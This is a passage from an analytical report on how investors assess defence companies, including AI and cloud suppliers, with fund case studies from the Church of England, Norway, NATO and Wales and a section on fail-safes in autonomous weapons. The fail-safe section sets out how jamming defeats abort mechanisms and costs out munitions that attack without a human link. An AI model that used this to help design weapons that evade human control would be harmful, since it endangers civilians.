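Most checks on companies cover how they make things. An arms factory may treat its workers well, keep honest accounts and cut its emissions, but the gravest harm comes when customers fire its weapons. Downstream due diligence checks who buys a product, how they use it and what harm it may do. The UN Working Group found that most defence companies did not carry out even basic human rights checks on production and sales, and that checks for risks in how customers use the products were "still largely absent".

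The industry's own codes help explain why. The UK Defence ESG (environmental, social and governance) Charter, published by the British trade association ADS, deals mainly with companies' operations and suppliers. It touches on the risks posed by end users, but *Principles for Responsible Defence Investment* points out that it does not discuss human rights due diligence or links to violations of IHL. The US Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct last updated its principles in 2010. They concentrate on bribery, suppliers' conduct and the rules for selling to government, and GRID's founders could find nothing in them on end use. Both codes cover misconduct that a defence ministry would want to prevent in a supplier, but neither requires the supplier to investigate the ministry.

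Investors' tools have a similar gap. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which investors use to rank companies in high-risk industries, has avoided the defence sector because the sector's main risks lie downstream, in how customers use its products. Other toolkits help investors with companies that operate in war zones, such as mining firms, but are less useful for companies that supply the weapons.

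The founders describe a "notable absence of guidance" on these downstream risks. That is fair for guidance aimed at investors, but their annex lists the UN Working Group's advice to the arms industry and a text from the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights that helps defence exporters prevent misuse of their products. GRID could give shareholders a reason to ask whether companies follow either one.

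### AI and cloud firms as defence companies

GRID's founders use "defence-related" for any company in the wider commercial network around the military, including suppliers of AI, communications and cyber security. They took this approach from the UN Working Group because armed forces now depend on products first built for civilians. Speech-to-text translation and recommendation algorithms, for example, are now used in intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons. Cloud storage can support mass surveillance and help an army find targets. Venture capital investment in defence-related companies rose by a third in 2024, to $31 billion.

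Ordinary screening works badly for such companies because it usually depends on the share of revenue that comes from weapons. Suppose a fund excludes every company above 5%. A cloud provider with sales of $200 billion and military contracts worth $2 billion is at 1%, so the fund can hold it. A drone start-up with $10 million of sales, all to one army, is at 100%, so the fund must reject it, even though the cloud provider's military business is 200 times larger and may affect far more people.

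The broad definition makes nearly every large technology company defence-related, and no investor can trace every customer of every software firm it owns. The concept note therefore proposes proportionate checks, which go deeper as the risk rises. An investor would need a quick way to tell a payroll system from a targeting system. This is easier for a product with one purpose than for a general AI model.

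### Secrecy and poor data

Investors depend on companies' published reports and on ESG data providers, which turn those reports into ratings. *Defence of Europe as a responsible investment* (2025) calls these providers a "vast new industry". Both sources are weak in defence because arms makers publish little about how they manage risks. They have confidentiality obligations to their government customers, and few laws require them to publish more.

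Data firms cannot make up for what companies keep secret, and they also disagree with each other. Participants in a discussion held by the Global Ethical Finance Initiative noted that providers define defence activity differently, set different thresholds and vary in how they treat enabling technologies. Two funds with identical policies could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same drone maker if they bought their data from different firms. Travers Smith adds that the data concentrate on supply chains and controversies, while most of the risk lies in end use. Controversies normally enter the data after journalists or campaigners have reported them, by which time the harm has happened. Sustainalytics, a large provider, has also stopped covering human rights issues in certain disputed territories.

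Investors could get more from companies if they all asked for the same things. Speakers on a panel held by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network, agreed that they needed clearer reporting on customers, contracts and safeguards, but were not asking for details of classified technology. In September 2026 ESG.Guide announced a separate campaign for transparency in defence, backed by investors with about €140 billion.

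### Autonomous weapons in the concept note

The concept note mentions autonomous weapons only as background. It lists them among the innovations changing the arms industry, and as one military use of software first made for consumers. The founders also observe that the programs that track and target enemy fighters from drones are becoming more independent. They propose no rule on any of this. Their list of controversial weapons does not include autonomous weapons, and they plan to cover "emergent" weapons but do not define the term.

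The concept note contains nothing on human control over attacks, testing and evaluation, fail-safes or states' legal reviews of new weapons. An investor could work out some questions from IHL, on which the founders want to base their guidance. For example, troops cannot easily distinguish civilians from combatants with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, so an investor has reason to ask how the maker tested it and how an operator can stop it. But two investors could draw very different questions from the same law, and a company could choose to answer the easier set. The revised project covers design and development, so the guidance could still deal with these subjects.

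### Assessing a maker of drone-targeting software

According to Travers Smith, GRID should help investors classify products and assess the risks of end use and of products reaching the wrong hands. Suppose a pension fund wants to apply GRID to a small private company whose software guides attack drones. The software highlights likely military vehicles on a pilot's screen. The pilot chooses one, and the software keeps the drone on course for the last kilometre even if jamming cuts the radio link.

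The fund starts with the product, as investors commonly do, according to Pedersen, a human rights specialist at the PRI. As described, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system because the pilot selects the target. It would become one if the software could search for another vehicle after losing the first, and the difference might be a single setting. The fund should ask what the drone does when it loses its target and who can change that behaviour. The company can answer with a user manual and a demonstration, unless its customer has classified them.

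The fund can then ask for the buyers' names, the export licences and the resale terms, and whether the company can withhold updates from a customer that misuses the product. It should also ask what stops someone from copying the software onto other drones. Because the company is private and wants the fund's money, the fund can insist on seeing contracts before it invests. A small shareholder in a listed arms maker would usually have to rely on published reports.

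Software that does well in tests can still make a high share of wrong suggestions where military vehicles are rare. Suppose the company reports that its software correctly highlights 98% of military vehicles and wrongly highlights only 2% of civilian ones. If 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and one in 50 is military, there would be 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. The software would highlight about 20 of each, so half of its suggestions would be wrong. If one vehicle in five were military, about 92% would be right. The fund should therefore ask where the company expects customers to use the software. It should also ask who ran the tests and how long pilots have to reject a bad suggestion.

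Official secrecy then stops the inquiry, because the army's trials, rules for opening fire and recordings of strikes are likely to be classified. The company may never have seen them, and if it has, it could break the law by sharing them. It may not even be allowed to say whether the state carried out a legal review. The fund could ask for an independent reviewer with security clearance to examine the material and report only a conclusion, but the government would have to agree. Otherwise, the fund has to judge the customer by its public record, including how it investigates civilian deaths. The fund still won't know how often crews using the software hit the wrong vehicle, which is probably what it most needs to know.

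### The charge that guidance makes arms investment respectable

Some critics think investors should not write such guidance at all. Khan (2026), in *The Business of Looking Away*, argues that the investment industry is reworking ESG standards to "facilitate and embrace defence investments" despite the sector's links to atrocities. Khan also notes that, in a strategy paper that never mentions human rights, the European Commission declared that its sustainable finance rules are no obstacle to arms investment. On this view, guidance like GRID would give fund managers a responsible-looking procedure for a decision they had already made on other grounds.

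Defenders of the guidance reply that investors are putting money into defence anyway. According to NATO (2026), its secretary general, Mark Rutte, told financial institutions in Ankara in July 2026 that those present had mobilised $217 billion for allied "defence, security and resilience", a category wider than weapons. IPE reports that the number of specialist defence funds nearly doubled to 30 by the end of 2025, and their assets had reached a record €29.5 billion by the end of February 2026. Rasmus Bessing, who helps run investments at the Danish pension provider PFA, told IPE that ESG in this field "is not really about pretending defence is a clean industry". He sees it as a sound framework for investors who have decided to take part.

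The flow of money does show that arms makers can raise capital without GRID's approval. Travers Smith, which wants more defence investment, says the main barriers to it are commercial, such as slow procurement and short contracts. The guidance is therefore unlikely to bring the industry much extra money, which weakens Khan's objection. But investors who follow it will have little influence over firms that depend on government contracts. EU governments spent €326 billion on defence in 2024, according to Eurosif (2026), a European association for sustainable investment.

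The reply also does not show that guidance would improve anyone's decisions. Shift's *Weapons, Dual Use tech and Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing from a business and human rights non-profit, describes pressure from governments and "strong commercial incentives" to join the sector. Many of GRID's readers will therefore be looking for reasons to invest. The concept note lists divestment as an option when talks with a company fail, but it does not require or forbid any decision. Khan's criticism would be much weaker if the final guidance specified when an investor should refuse, such as when a company will not disclose its customers.

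Private funds already have a model for a firmer rule. At the end of June 2026 Invest Europe, an association of private equity and venture capital firms, published a standard clause for contracts between fund managers and their investors. Travers Smith, which helped draft it, says the clause bars a short list of prohibited activities and allows other defence investments on certain conditions. The company must be in a "friendly" country, and the manager must check compliance with export rules and try to ensure that the company has policies for managing serious human rights risks. Investors can enforce a signed clause, but they may struggle to prove a breach. This is because the manager only has to "have regard" to the UN Guiding Principles, and a company can write a human rights policy without learning what its customers did with the product.

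## How funds apply their own rules: the Church of England, Norway and the NATO Innovation Fund

Funds had rules on arms makers long before GRID, mostly written with missiles and warships in mind. These rules still determine whether a fund may own a drone maker or a cloud provider that works for an army. Some have been in force long enough to show what they cost and whether companies respond.

### Two Church funds with the same advice

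The Church Commissioners for England, where GRID's leader Daniel Neale works, manage an endowment of £11.1 billion. The Church of England Pensions Board invests £3.2 billion for retired clergy and church workers. Both take advice from the Church's Ethical Investment Advisory Group, though neither has to follow it. The group updated its paper on defence in November 2025, and *Defence and Ethics* (Pariy, 2025) summarises that paper for a forum of British investment professionals. The group recommends that the funds avoid any company involved in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines, however little it earns from them. For conventional weapons, it recommends a limit on the share of revenue that a company may earn from military sales.

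Two Church of England funds changed their defence limits in opposite directions. On 2 December 2025 the Church Commissioners announced that they were scrapping their 10% limit, which had stood since 2010. A week later the Pensions Board halved its limit and now excludes companies that earn more than 5% of their revenue from defence, according to IPE.

The Pensions Board had been struck by the advisers' warning that nobody can guarantee how an army will use a weapon. In a survey of its members, 82% of those who replied had wanted it to support peacebuilding and human rights. Markets Group's *Church of England Pensions Board reconsiders defense exposure, targets dual-use tech* adds that the board worried about "opaque and porous" export controls. The board accepts that it helps pay for British defence anyway, because UK pension schemes have to hold government bonds.

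The Commissioners' new rules depend first on where a company is based. Church Times' *Church Commissioners change policy to allow investment in UK defence companies* (2025) reports that a British company may now earn most of its revenue from weapons. Different rules apply to companies from NATO countries and from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from other countries still face something close to the old 10% limit, except for suppliers of things like catering. The fund rejects makers of controversial weapons and any company based in an "oppressive regime". It may accept an allied company with a minor link to nuclear weapons, such as one that makes non-essential equipment for nuclear submarines. Neale denied that this was a "back-door route" to investing in nuclear weapons.

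Because the first screen is based on a company's home country rather than its customers, a British firm that sells to a repressive government passes, while a South Korean firm that arms only Poland may fail. Neale said the fund would take customers into account but could not exclude companies automatically on that basis, because it lacks real-time data on sales. Sweden's state pension funds have had the same difficulty. According to IPE, three campaign groups reported in November 2025 that these funds had invested nearly $500 million in 12 companies with alleged links to Myanmar's military regime, including India's Bharat Electronics.

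A judgement is also harder to check than a numerical limit. Anyone with a company's accounts can roughly test the Pensions Board's 5% rule, but the Commissioners do not publish their list of oppressive regimes, and a spokesperson would not say whether Israel was on it. Their own Assets Committee oversees compliance, and the fund typically reviews its policy every two years, according to the Church Commissioners' *Responsible and Ethical Investment Policy* (2024). Outsiders can only complain, and the Anglican Pacifist Fellowship's *Church Commissioners policy on arms investment* encourages members to write to their bishops.

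### Missiles, uniforms and cloud storage

Neale defended the change with an example. Under the old rule, the Commissioners could own a conglomerate that made 9% of its revenue from missiles, but not a clothing firm that made 12% from selling uniforms to the Ministry of Defence. If the conglomerate had sales of £40 billion and the clothing firm £50 million, the Commissioners could own a business selling £3.6 billion of missiles a year but not one selling £6 million of uniforms.

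The Pensions Board's lower limit solves only part of this problem. It excludes the missile maker in Neale's example, but also a clothing firm with only 6% of its sales in uniforms. A conglomerate with £40 billion in sales would still pass if 4% of them, or £1.6 billion, came from missiles.

The cloud provider from the GRID example falls below both limits, because its $2 billion of military contracts make up 1% of its sales. It could increase them fivefold, to $10 billion a year, and still satisfy the Pensions Board. If its total sales doubled, the amount allowed would double too. An army that rents computing power for a targeting system may spend little compared with what banks and shops spend on the same servers, so the revenue share is almost no guide to what the army can do with that computing power.

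The Commissioners' approach could in principle catch this case, since an analyst can ask what the provider sells and to whom. But the company may not know what is on its servers, and its military customers may forbid it to tell investors what it does know. The Church's advisers wrote that technology has drawn companies from outside the defence sector into wars, which makes the boundary of a defence investment "more permeable", according to Church Times' *Pensions Board tightens limit on investments in defence companies* (2026). The Pensions Board says it will look for better data on dual-use firms.

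### Norway's fund and the bulldozer case

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It invests the state's petroleum income in more than 7,000 companies. Until November 2025 its ethical rules had more outside supervision than those of the Church funds. The finance ministry wrote the criteria, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and made recommendations, and the board of Norges Bank, the central bank, decided. Both the recommendations and the decisions were public. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* records that the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice in that period.

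Product criteria exclude companies that make listed weapons, whoever buys them. Other criteria cover conduct, and for these the Council weighs how serious a violation is and how closely the company is involved. In war zones, it considers how far a company's contribution makes the violation possible, whether that contribution is regular, and whether the company has adapted its product for the conflict.

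This conduct test can apply to civilian technology. In 2025 the Council recommended excluding an American company whose bulldozers reached Israel through the US authorities. According to the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*, the bulldozers were modified for military use and then used to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully and on a large scale. Similar reasoning could apply to software. A standard cloud contract would probably be too remote from any particular strike, but a tool that a company had adapted to pick targets in a war would meet at least one of the Council's conditions.

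The criterion on arms sales has proved narrower. It applies to companies that sell weapons to a state at war that uses them in serious and systematic breach of the rules on the conduct of hostilities. The weapons must be of a type that can be used to target civilians in particular, and deliveries must be current or recent. The Council examined suppliers to Israel in 2024 and 2025 and recommended no exclusions under this criterion. Some relevant suppliers were already excluded from the fund for other reasons. Others had stopped delivering, or sold equipment that the criterion was not meant to cover. A company that supplies only software for recommending targets might argue that it does not sell weapons.

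### What exclusion cost Norway

Norges Bank's investment arm, NBIM, publishes how these rules affect the fund's returns. According to its *Responsible investment 2025*, excluding companies for their products has reduced the cumulative return on the fund's share index by about 3.51 percentage points since 2006, or 0.04 points a year. Weapons account for most of this and tobacco for some of the rest. Excluding companies for bad conduct added about 1.10 points. Altogether, the index returned 2.42 points less than it would have without any ethical exclusions.

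An annual loss of 0.04 percentage points turns a return of 8% into 7.96%. On $1 trillion of shares that is $400 million a year, a large sum in total but hard to notice in one person's pension. The size of the loss also depends on the period measured, and a long peace could turn it into a gain. Over the ten years to early 2026, global shares returned 198% and defence shares 320%, with most of the difference arising after the invasion of Ukraine, according to a Morningstar analyst quoted by IPE.

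### Suspension and review

The Norwegian rules lost political support before their cost became large. After a dispute over the fund's holdings in Israeli companies, Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called for a review in October 2025. On 7 November, after a vote in parliament, the ministry replaced the guidelines with temporary ones. The Council may no longer recommend exclusions and instead sends the bank confidential risk assessments. The bank may reverse old exclusions but cannot make new ones on ethical grounds.

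A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, reported on 15 October 2026. It wants Norges Bank to try to influence a company first and exclude it if that fails, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). The Council would still assess companies, but the bank would decide how to respond. The committee wants the list of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them to stay public. It also proposes exempting nuclear weapons makers from the ban if they are based in nuclear-armed states that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

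The exception was controversial. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund cannot own the companies that make them. Gjedrem went further and said it was ethical to produce nuclear weapons within the treaty, as quoted in *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*, by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority Labour government needs for its budget, attacked the plan, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. A public consultation comes next, and Reuters reports that parliament is due to vote in June 2027.

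Norway's fund has an independent investigator, published reasons and two decades of precedent. The government still suspended the fund's main sanction within weeks, without requiring anything from the companies that benefited.

### Funds that dropped exclusions, and one that added them

Other Nordic investors relaxed their rules sooner. PFA, a large Danish pension provider, lifted its ban on big European arms companies in 2022 and says its defence investments returned 371% over the next 34 months, against 38% for a broad world index. Its holdings in the sector grew from 793 million kroner before the invasion of Ukraine to 7.7 billion (about €1 billion) by late 2025. In Sweden, KPA Pension dropped a blanket ban dating from the 1990s after about two years of talks with clients and others, though it still excludes controversial weapons.

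AkademikerPension, another Danish fund, readmitted nine companies with links to nuclear weapons in Europe. In March 2026 it excluded four others over possible involvement in American and Chinese nuclear programmes. The fund sorted these companies by whose nuclear weapons were involved. The Commissioners' preference for British and allied firms and the Norwegian committee's exception have a similar basis. Investors who distinguish between nuclear weapons in this way might well do the same with autonomous weapons, and accept a system in an allied state that they would refuse to finance in a rival one.

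By contrast, the pension fund of Waltham Forest, a London borough, decided in March 2026 to stop investing in defence altogether, after advisers found that this would not do significant financial harm. London boroughs pool their investments, so the fund could not simply sell the shares. It has asked the pool's manager to create separate funds that other boroughs can also use. Pension schemes that hold shares through pooled or index funds often face this obstacle, whatever their own policies.

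### Autonomous weapons by name

Neither the Church's advisers nor the Norwegian government lists autonomous weapons among the weapons a fund must avoid. Norway's criterion covers weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use" and lists eight examples, including biological weapons and cluster munitions.

In 2020 an earlier Norwegian government committee called lethal autonomous weapons "problematic as a matter of principle" and suggested excluding companies involved in developing them. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, called the proposal groundbreaking and noted that other investors had followed Norway's weapons rules before. Most of the changes in the 2021 revision of the guidelines came from that committee's report, including the criterion on arms sales to states at war, but the revision did not add autonomous weapons to the list of excluded weapons.

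A fund that wanted to add autonomous weapons to its exclusions would need a definition, and no treaty provides one. It could borrow the Geneva experts' draft definition, which would cover the Harpy but not Maven or any other decision-support system. Norway's test, which considers a weapon's normal use, is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because their normal use depends on where the army sends them. A cluster bomb scatters submunitions every time someone drops it, whereas an autonomous weapon aimed at radars in an empty desert may harm no civilians.

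Deciding which component makers to exclude would be another problem. The Council found it hard to decide which components of a nuclear weapon were important enough to justify excluding their makers, and in 2017 it hired an expert to advise. Many of those components have no other use, but the camera, chip and image-recognition model in an attack drone may be the same as those in a delivery robot.

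### Whether exclusion makes capital more expensive

If a large fund did exclude these companies, other investors would have to hold more of their shares than they would otherwise choose. Those investors would want a higher expected return for the extra risk, so the share price would fall until the expected return was high enough. The companies would then raise less money from each new share they sold, and some of their projects would no longer be worthwhile.

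The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect should be in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). It depends mainly on how much of investors' money stays away, how large the targeted companies are within the market, and how closely their shares move with other shares. In the standard model of share prices, on which they build, the rise in the cost of capital can be written as:

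Δ = *P* × *d* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *q* / (1 − *q*)

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and *d* is the targeted companies' fraction of total market value. *v* is the variance of the targeted shares' returns divided by the variance of the market's returns, and *ρ* is the correlation between the targeted shares' returns and those of all other shares. *q* is the fraction of investors' money that excludes the targeted companies. If the targeted shares moved exactly like the rest of the market, *ρ* would be 1 and the effect would vanish, because the remaining investors could buy them in place of other shares without taking more risk. The last term measures how much more of the targeted shares each remaining investor has to hold.

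Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investing changes American companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They also detected no change in the cost of capital of companies that joined or left an ethical share index.

Defence shares are a smaller target than the one they studied, but move less closely with the market. Assume that shares earn 5 percentage points more than safe assets, that defence companies make up 2% of the market, that *v* is 1.5 and that *ρ* is 0.7. The formula then gives these results:

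| Share of investors' money that excludes defence | Rise in the cost of capital, in percentage points | Extra cost per year on £1 billion of new capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0012 | £12,000 |
| 10% | 0.0085 | £85,000 |
| 50% | 0.077 | £770,000 |
| 90% | 0.69 | £6.9 million |

The first row roughly represents Norway's fund alone, which held about 1.5% of the world's listed shares at the time of the 2020 proposal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway wealth fund must have wider human rights view when blacklisting firms*. If other investors copied Norway until a tenth of all money avoided the excluded companies, the effect would be seven times larger but still too small for a finance director to notice. Doubling both *d* and *v* would multiply every figure by four, which would not change the conclusion. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would have even less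 effect. If their makers were 0.1% of the market and nothing else changed, the figure in the second row would fall to about 0.0004 points.

The model may understate the effect because it assumes that investors readily swap one share for another, and in practice many do not. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, which many institutions avoid, had returned more than comparable shares. This is consistent with exclusion having depressed their prices, though the risk of lawsuits may explain part of the difference. Banks can also do more damage than shareholders, since a small company that cannot open an account or get insurance cannot turn to the stock market instead.

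The recent record of arms makers nevertheless supports the sceptics. Many funds still excluded defence companies in 2022, but the companies' share prices rose sharply because governments were ordering more weapons. High share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise capital, so the funds that stayed out gave up returns without restricting arms makers' access to it.

Exclusion could still work through stigma. ICAN (2026) told the Gjedrem committee that Norway's rules had helped dismantle production lines for inhumane weapons, and that other investors use the rules as a reference. That may be right for cluster munitions, although a treaty had already created much of the stigma around them, and Textron's decision to stop making them had more to do with lost export sales.

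### Votes and talks

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and use their votes. Norway has some evidence for this from a case involving dual-use technology. In 2023 it placed two companies under observation because they were partners of a state-owned telecoms firm in Myanmar, where surveillance of the network enabled serious abuses. The Council held several meetings with them in 2025. The companies reported that they had separated organisationally and financially from the state firm, and they set up regular human rights checks after talks with campaign groups. They changed their arrangements while the fund was their shareholder, but it is not known whether fewer people suffered as a result.

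They also knew that the fund might exclude them. An owner with no credible way to leave has less influence, and NBIM acknowledges that "as a minority investor, we cannot direct companies to take action". Its attention is also limited. In 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with companies, discussing capital management in 863 of them and human rights in 84, though the companies in those 84 meetings made up 19% of its share portfolio by value.

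One advantage of engagement on military AI is that the largest suppliers of computing power are listed companies in which most pension funds already own shares. Norway's fund could question them without buying anything, and a 1.5% stake in the example cloud provider would correspond to $30 million a year of military sales. Shareholders can vote to demand a report on how armies use a product, as some Microsoft shareholders have tried to do, but they cannot make a defence ministry declassify the information. A fund that lends its shares to other traders for a fee also cannot vote them until it gets them back.

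### The NATO Innovation Fund and young companies

Investors have more power over a company that has not yet sold shares to the public. Suppose a drone start-up raises €20 million from investors who value it at €80 million before the investment. The new investors get 20% of the company. If several funds decline and the remaining bidders value it at only €40 million, they get a third of the company for the same sum. Shareholders who exclude a listed arms maker never affect it on that scale.

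The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund of more than €1 billion backed by 24 of the alliance's governments, invests at this stage. *Responsible Investing in Defence, Security and Resilience*, a 2025 paper by the fund's vice-chair and two colleagues (Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham), describes how the fund screens companies. It argues that ordinary ESG checklists are not enough for AI in military decisions, autonomous systems, biotechnology and quantum technology. The fund therefore uses a Responsible Use Framework based on NATO's own principles, which for AI include lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off.

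Under its four-part framework, the fund examines whether operators and the public can trust the technology as designed and deployed, whether the company has adequate accountability and governance, and whether its safeguards reduce the risks, then monitors and guides the company as it grows. For an autonomous drone, the fund looks at how the maker tests and validates the system, what data it used for training, and how fighting affects the flow of new data back to the developers. This flow matters because a drone trained on clear video may meet smoke, jamming and camouflage at the front, and the maker may get few recordings to help correct it.

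These questions are much better than asking what percentage of revenue comes from defence, because an engineer could answer them and a bad answer would reveal something about the weapon. But Murray and colleagues set no pass mark and do not say what happens if a company fails the assessment after the fund has invested. They do not promise to publish results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has ever stopped a deal. The fund is also an interested party. In the same paper, Murray and colleagues urge banks and pension funds to revisit their exclusion lists, which they blame for holding back production and innovation.

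The European Investment Bank Group, a public lender, has already loosened one such rule. After 14 European prime ministers wrote to it in March 2024, it dropped a requirement that dual-use companies expect more than half of their revenue from civilian customers, so a start-up with mostly military sales can now qualify for its support.

A software start-up that a venture fund already owns can also turn to defence work before the fund's term ends, Neale told Arrowsmith in *Investors take another look at defence*. The Commissioners are working out with their fund managers when they can use excuse rights, which let an investor sit out a particular deal. These rights are most useful before the fund invests, because once a translation company, for example, has started selling to an army, its early backers may have to wait years for a buyer.

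Opposition from some investors helped limit the German drone maker Quantum Systems to reconnaissance and surveillance as it expanded its military work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That limit may not last. The company has since considered merging with Stark, which makes attack drones, and used a funding round to let uncomfortable shareholders sell. Those who sold gave up their say in whether its drones would carry weapons.

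### Conditions on public money in Wales

Governments that fund companies can attach conditions that a shareholder could not get. On 30 November 2026 the Welsh Government published a framework for its grants, loans and other direct support to the defence sector. It will not support an organisation whose Welsh operations make arms or arms components for export to certain countries, directly or knowingly through a third party. The Welsh Government's *First ever Defence Ethical Investment Framework for Wales published* defines these as countries on which the International Court of Justice has imposed provisional measures, or against which it has given final judgment, under the Genocide or Torture Conventions. It currently names Israel, Myanmar and Syria.

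This test is based on who the customer is, which the Church Commissioners found impossible to check automatically. It uses a public court record, whereas the Commissioners use an unpublished list. Ministers still have to interpret the test. The same court ruled in 2007 that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but Serbia is not among the three countries.

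A company that needs no grant can ignore the framework, which ministers will review within twelve months. The word "knowingly" also leaves a gap for components that go through a foreign assembly line before anyone decides which air force will get them. The announcement does not mention AI, so a Cardiff firm that trained a targeting model for one of the listed countries would lose its grant only if officials counted software as an arms component.

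## Fail-safe mechanisms and the US directive on autonomous weapons

An investor can ask a drone maker how an operator stops its weapon, but the operator can stop it only if the design allows it. Fail-safes are design features that bring a system to a less dangerous state when something goes wrong. Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the US Defense Department, has set rules on fail-safes in autonomous weapons since 2012.

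### Why a weapon has no simple safe state

In a lift, electric power holds the brake open against springs. If the power fails, the springs close the brake and the cabin stops. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop in and end the chain reaction. The fuel still needs cooling for a long time afterwards, as the Fukushima disaster showed in 2011, but the engineers at least know they want the reactor stopped and cool.

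When designers decide how a weapon should fail, they can only choose whose risk to reduce. A weapon in flight has no safe state, because a drone that cuts its engine falls with its explosive on whatever is below. An air-defence battery that switches itself off hurts nobody directly, but it leaves the people behind it open to attack.

Faults are also harder to detect in a weapon than in a lift. A lift has a device that directly measures the danger, which is excessive speed, but no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. A weapon can detect that it has lost radio contact, that its time limit has passed or that an image matches its target poorly, but these are only rough signs that an attack is going wrong.

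An enemy can also exploit a weapon's fail-safe. Nobody gains from falsely triggering a lift's emergency brake, but an army that learns that a drone turns back when it loses contact will buy jammers, because triggering the fail-safe is then the cheapest defence against the drone.

### The main kinds of fail-safe

| Kind | Trigger | Less dangerous state | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | An operator sends a stop command | The weapon breaks off and circles or flies away | The link is down, or the operator notices the problem too late |
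| Limits on time and area | Time runs out, or the weapon reaches a boundary | It attacks nothing outside the limits | False navigation signals shift the boundary, or civilians are inside it |
| Return or self-destruction when the link is lost | No valid signal for a set number of seconds | It flies home, or blows up away from people | A jammer can trigger it at will, and the weapon may not know where it is |
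| Refusal when uncertain | The software's confidence falls below a threshold | It holds fire or asks the operator | The software is confident and wrong |

An operator can react to something the designers did not foresee, such as a school bus pulling up beside the target, but reacting takes time. Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres per second, its video takes one second to reach the operator, the operator needs three seconds to recognise the bus, and the stop command takes another second to arrive. The munition travels 250 metres in those five seconds, so if it is closer than that when the bus appears, the command arrives too late.

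Limits on a weapon's search area and time reduce the number of people and objects it could strike by mistake, and they need no radio link or image recognition. Reducing the area from 100 square kilometres to 4, and the time from two hours to ten minutes, cuts civilians' exposure by a factor of 300 (25 for area times 12 for time) if civilian traffic is equally dense in both areas. The limits don't protect civilians who remain inside the smaller area, so a commander still has to know who is there.

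Self-destruct mechanisms can fail, as those in scattered landmines sometimes do. In a drone, a working mechanism can also endanger people on the ground, since the drone may lose its communications link over a village.

Someone has to set the confidence threshold below which the system will not attack. A higher threshold prevents more mistaken attacks but lets more real targets escape, so a commander under pressure has a reason to lower it. The software's confidence is also least reliable for objects unlike those in its training data. If that data included no tractors carrying irrigation pipes, the software might identify one as a rocket launcher with 97% confidence.

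Designers can combine these features, but a single jammer may defeat several of them. If it blocks both the radio and satellite navigation, the operator can't abort the attack, and the weapon can't reliably determine whether it is inside its boundary and may not be able to return.

### A loitering munition whose link is jammed

Many loitering munitions circle and dive like the Harpy, but a crew picks the target. Suppose a crew 30 kilometres away has chosen a truck-mounted rocket launcher on its video screen. The munition starts its approach, but a minute before it would hit, a jammer cuts its link to the crew.

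The weapon could continue its attack, but nobody could then call it off. If it flies to the launcher truck's last known position and the truck is moving at 60 kilometres an hour, it will miss by a kilometre. If it follows the truck with its own camera, it has a better chance, although it may switch to a similar truck when the first one passes under trees.

A munition that loses its link to jamming could abort by circling until the link returns or by flying home. Circling drains the battery, and the jammer may also have blocked the navigation it needs to fly home. Some munitions cannot land safely with a live warhead, so they self-destruct when they abort. Aborting also leaves the enemy launcher intact, and it may fire on the crew's own side, so armies do not regard aborting as safe.

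The weapon could also crash, which is likely if nobody programmed it to respond to a lost link. Its warhead may then explode among people nobody chose to attack, or fail to explode and remain on the ground like a dud submunition.

The pressure on an army becomes clear when it fires many of these weapons. Suppose it buys 1,000 munitions at $20,000 each. Every one reaches a target that its crew has chosen, but jamming cuts the link to 600 of them. With a working link, operators would call off one attack in 20.

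| Response to jamming | Attacks completed | Of these, attacks the operator would have stopped | Cost per completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 980 | 30 | About $20,400 |
| Abort, with the munition lost | 380 | 0 | About $52,600 |
| Crash | 380 | 0, but 600 munitions come down in unplanned places | About $52,600 |

Munitions that continue after losing their link carry out 30 attacks that a person would have prevented. Aborting prevents those 30 but also forgoes 570 attacks that the operators wanted. An army whose munitions now abort could pay up to about $31,500 more per munition for software that completes the attack without a link, and still spend no more per completed attack. That amount would be much smaller if aborted munitions usually returned intact.

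Russian and Ukrainian forces also avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, but the drone has to carry the spool, the cable can snag, and its length limits the drone's range. Jamming therefore still gives militaries a reason to make longer-range weapons autonomous.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting group, calls the January 2023 version the first major update. That version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies to the whole department, including the armed services. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has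 selected. It excludes mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, which include much decision-support software.

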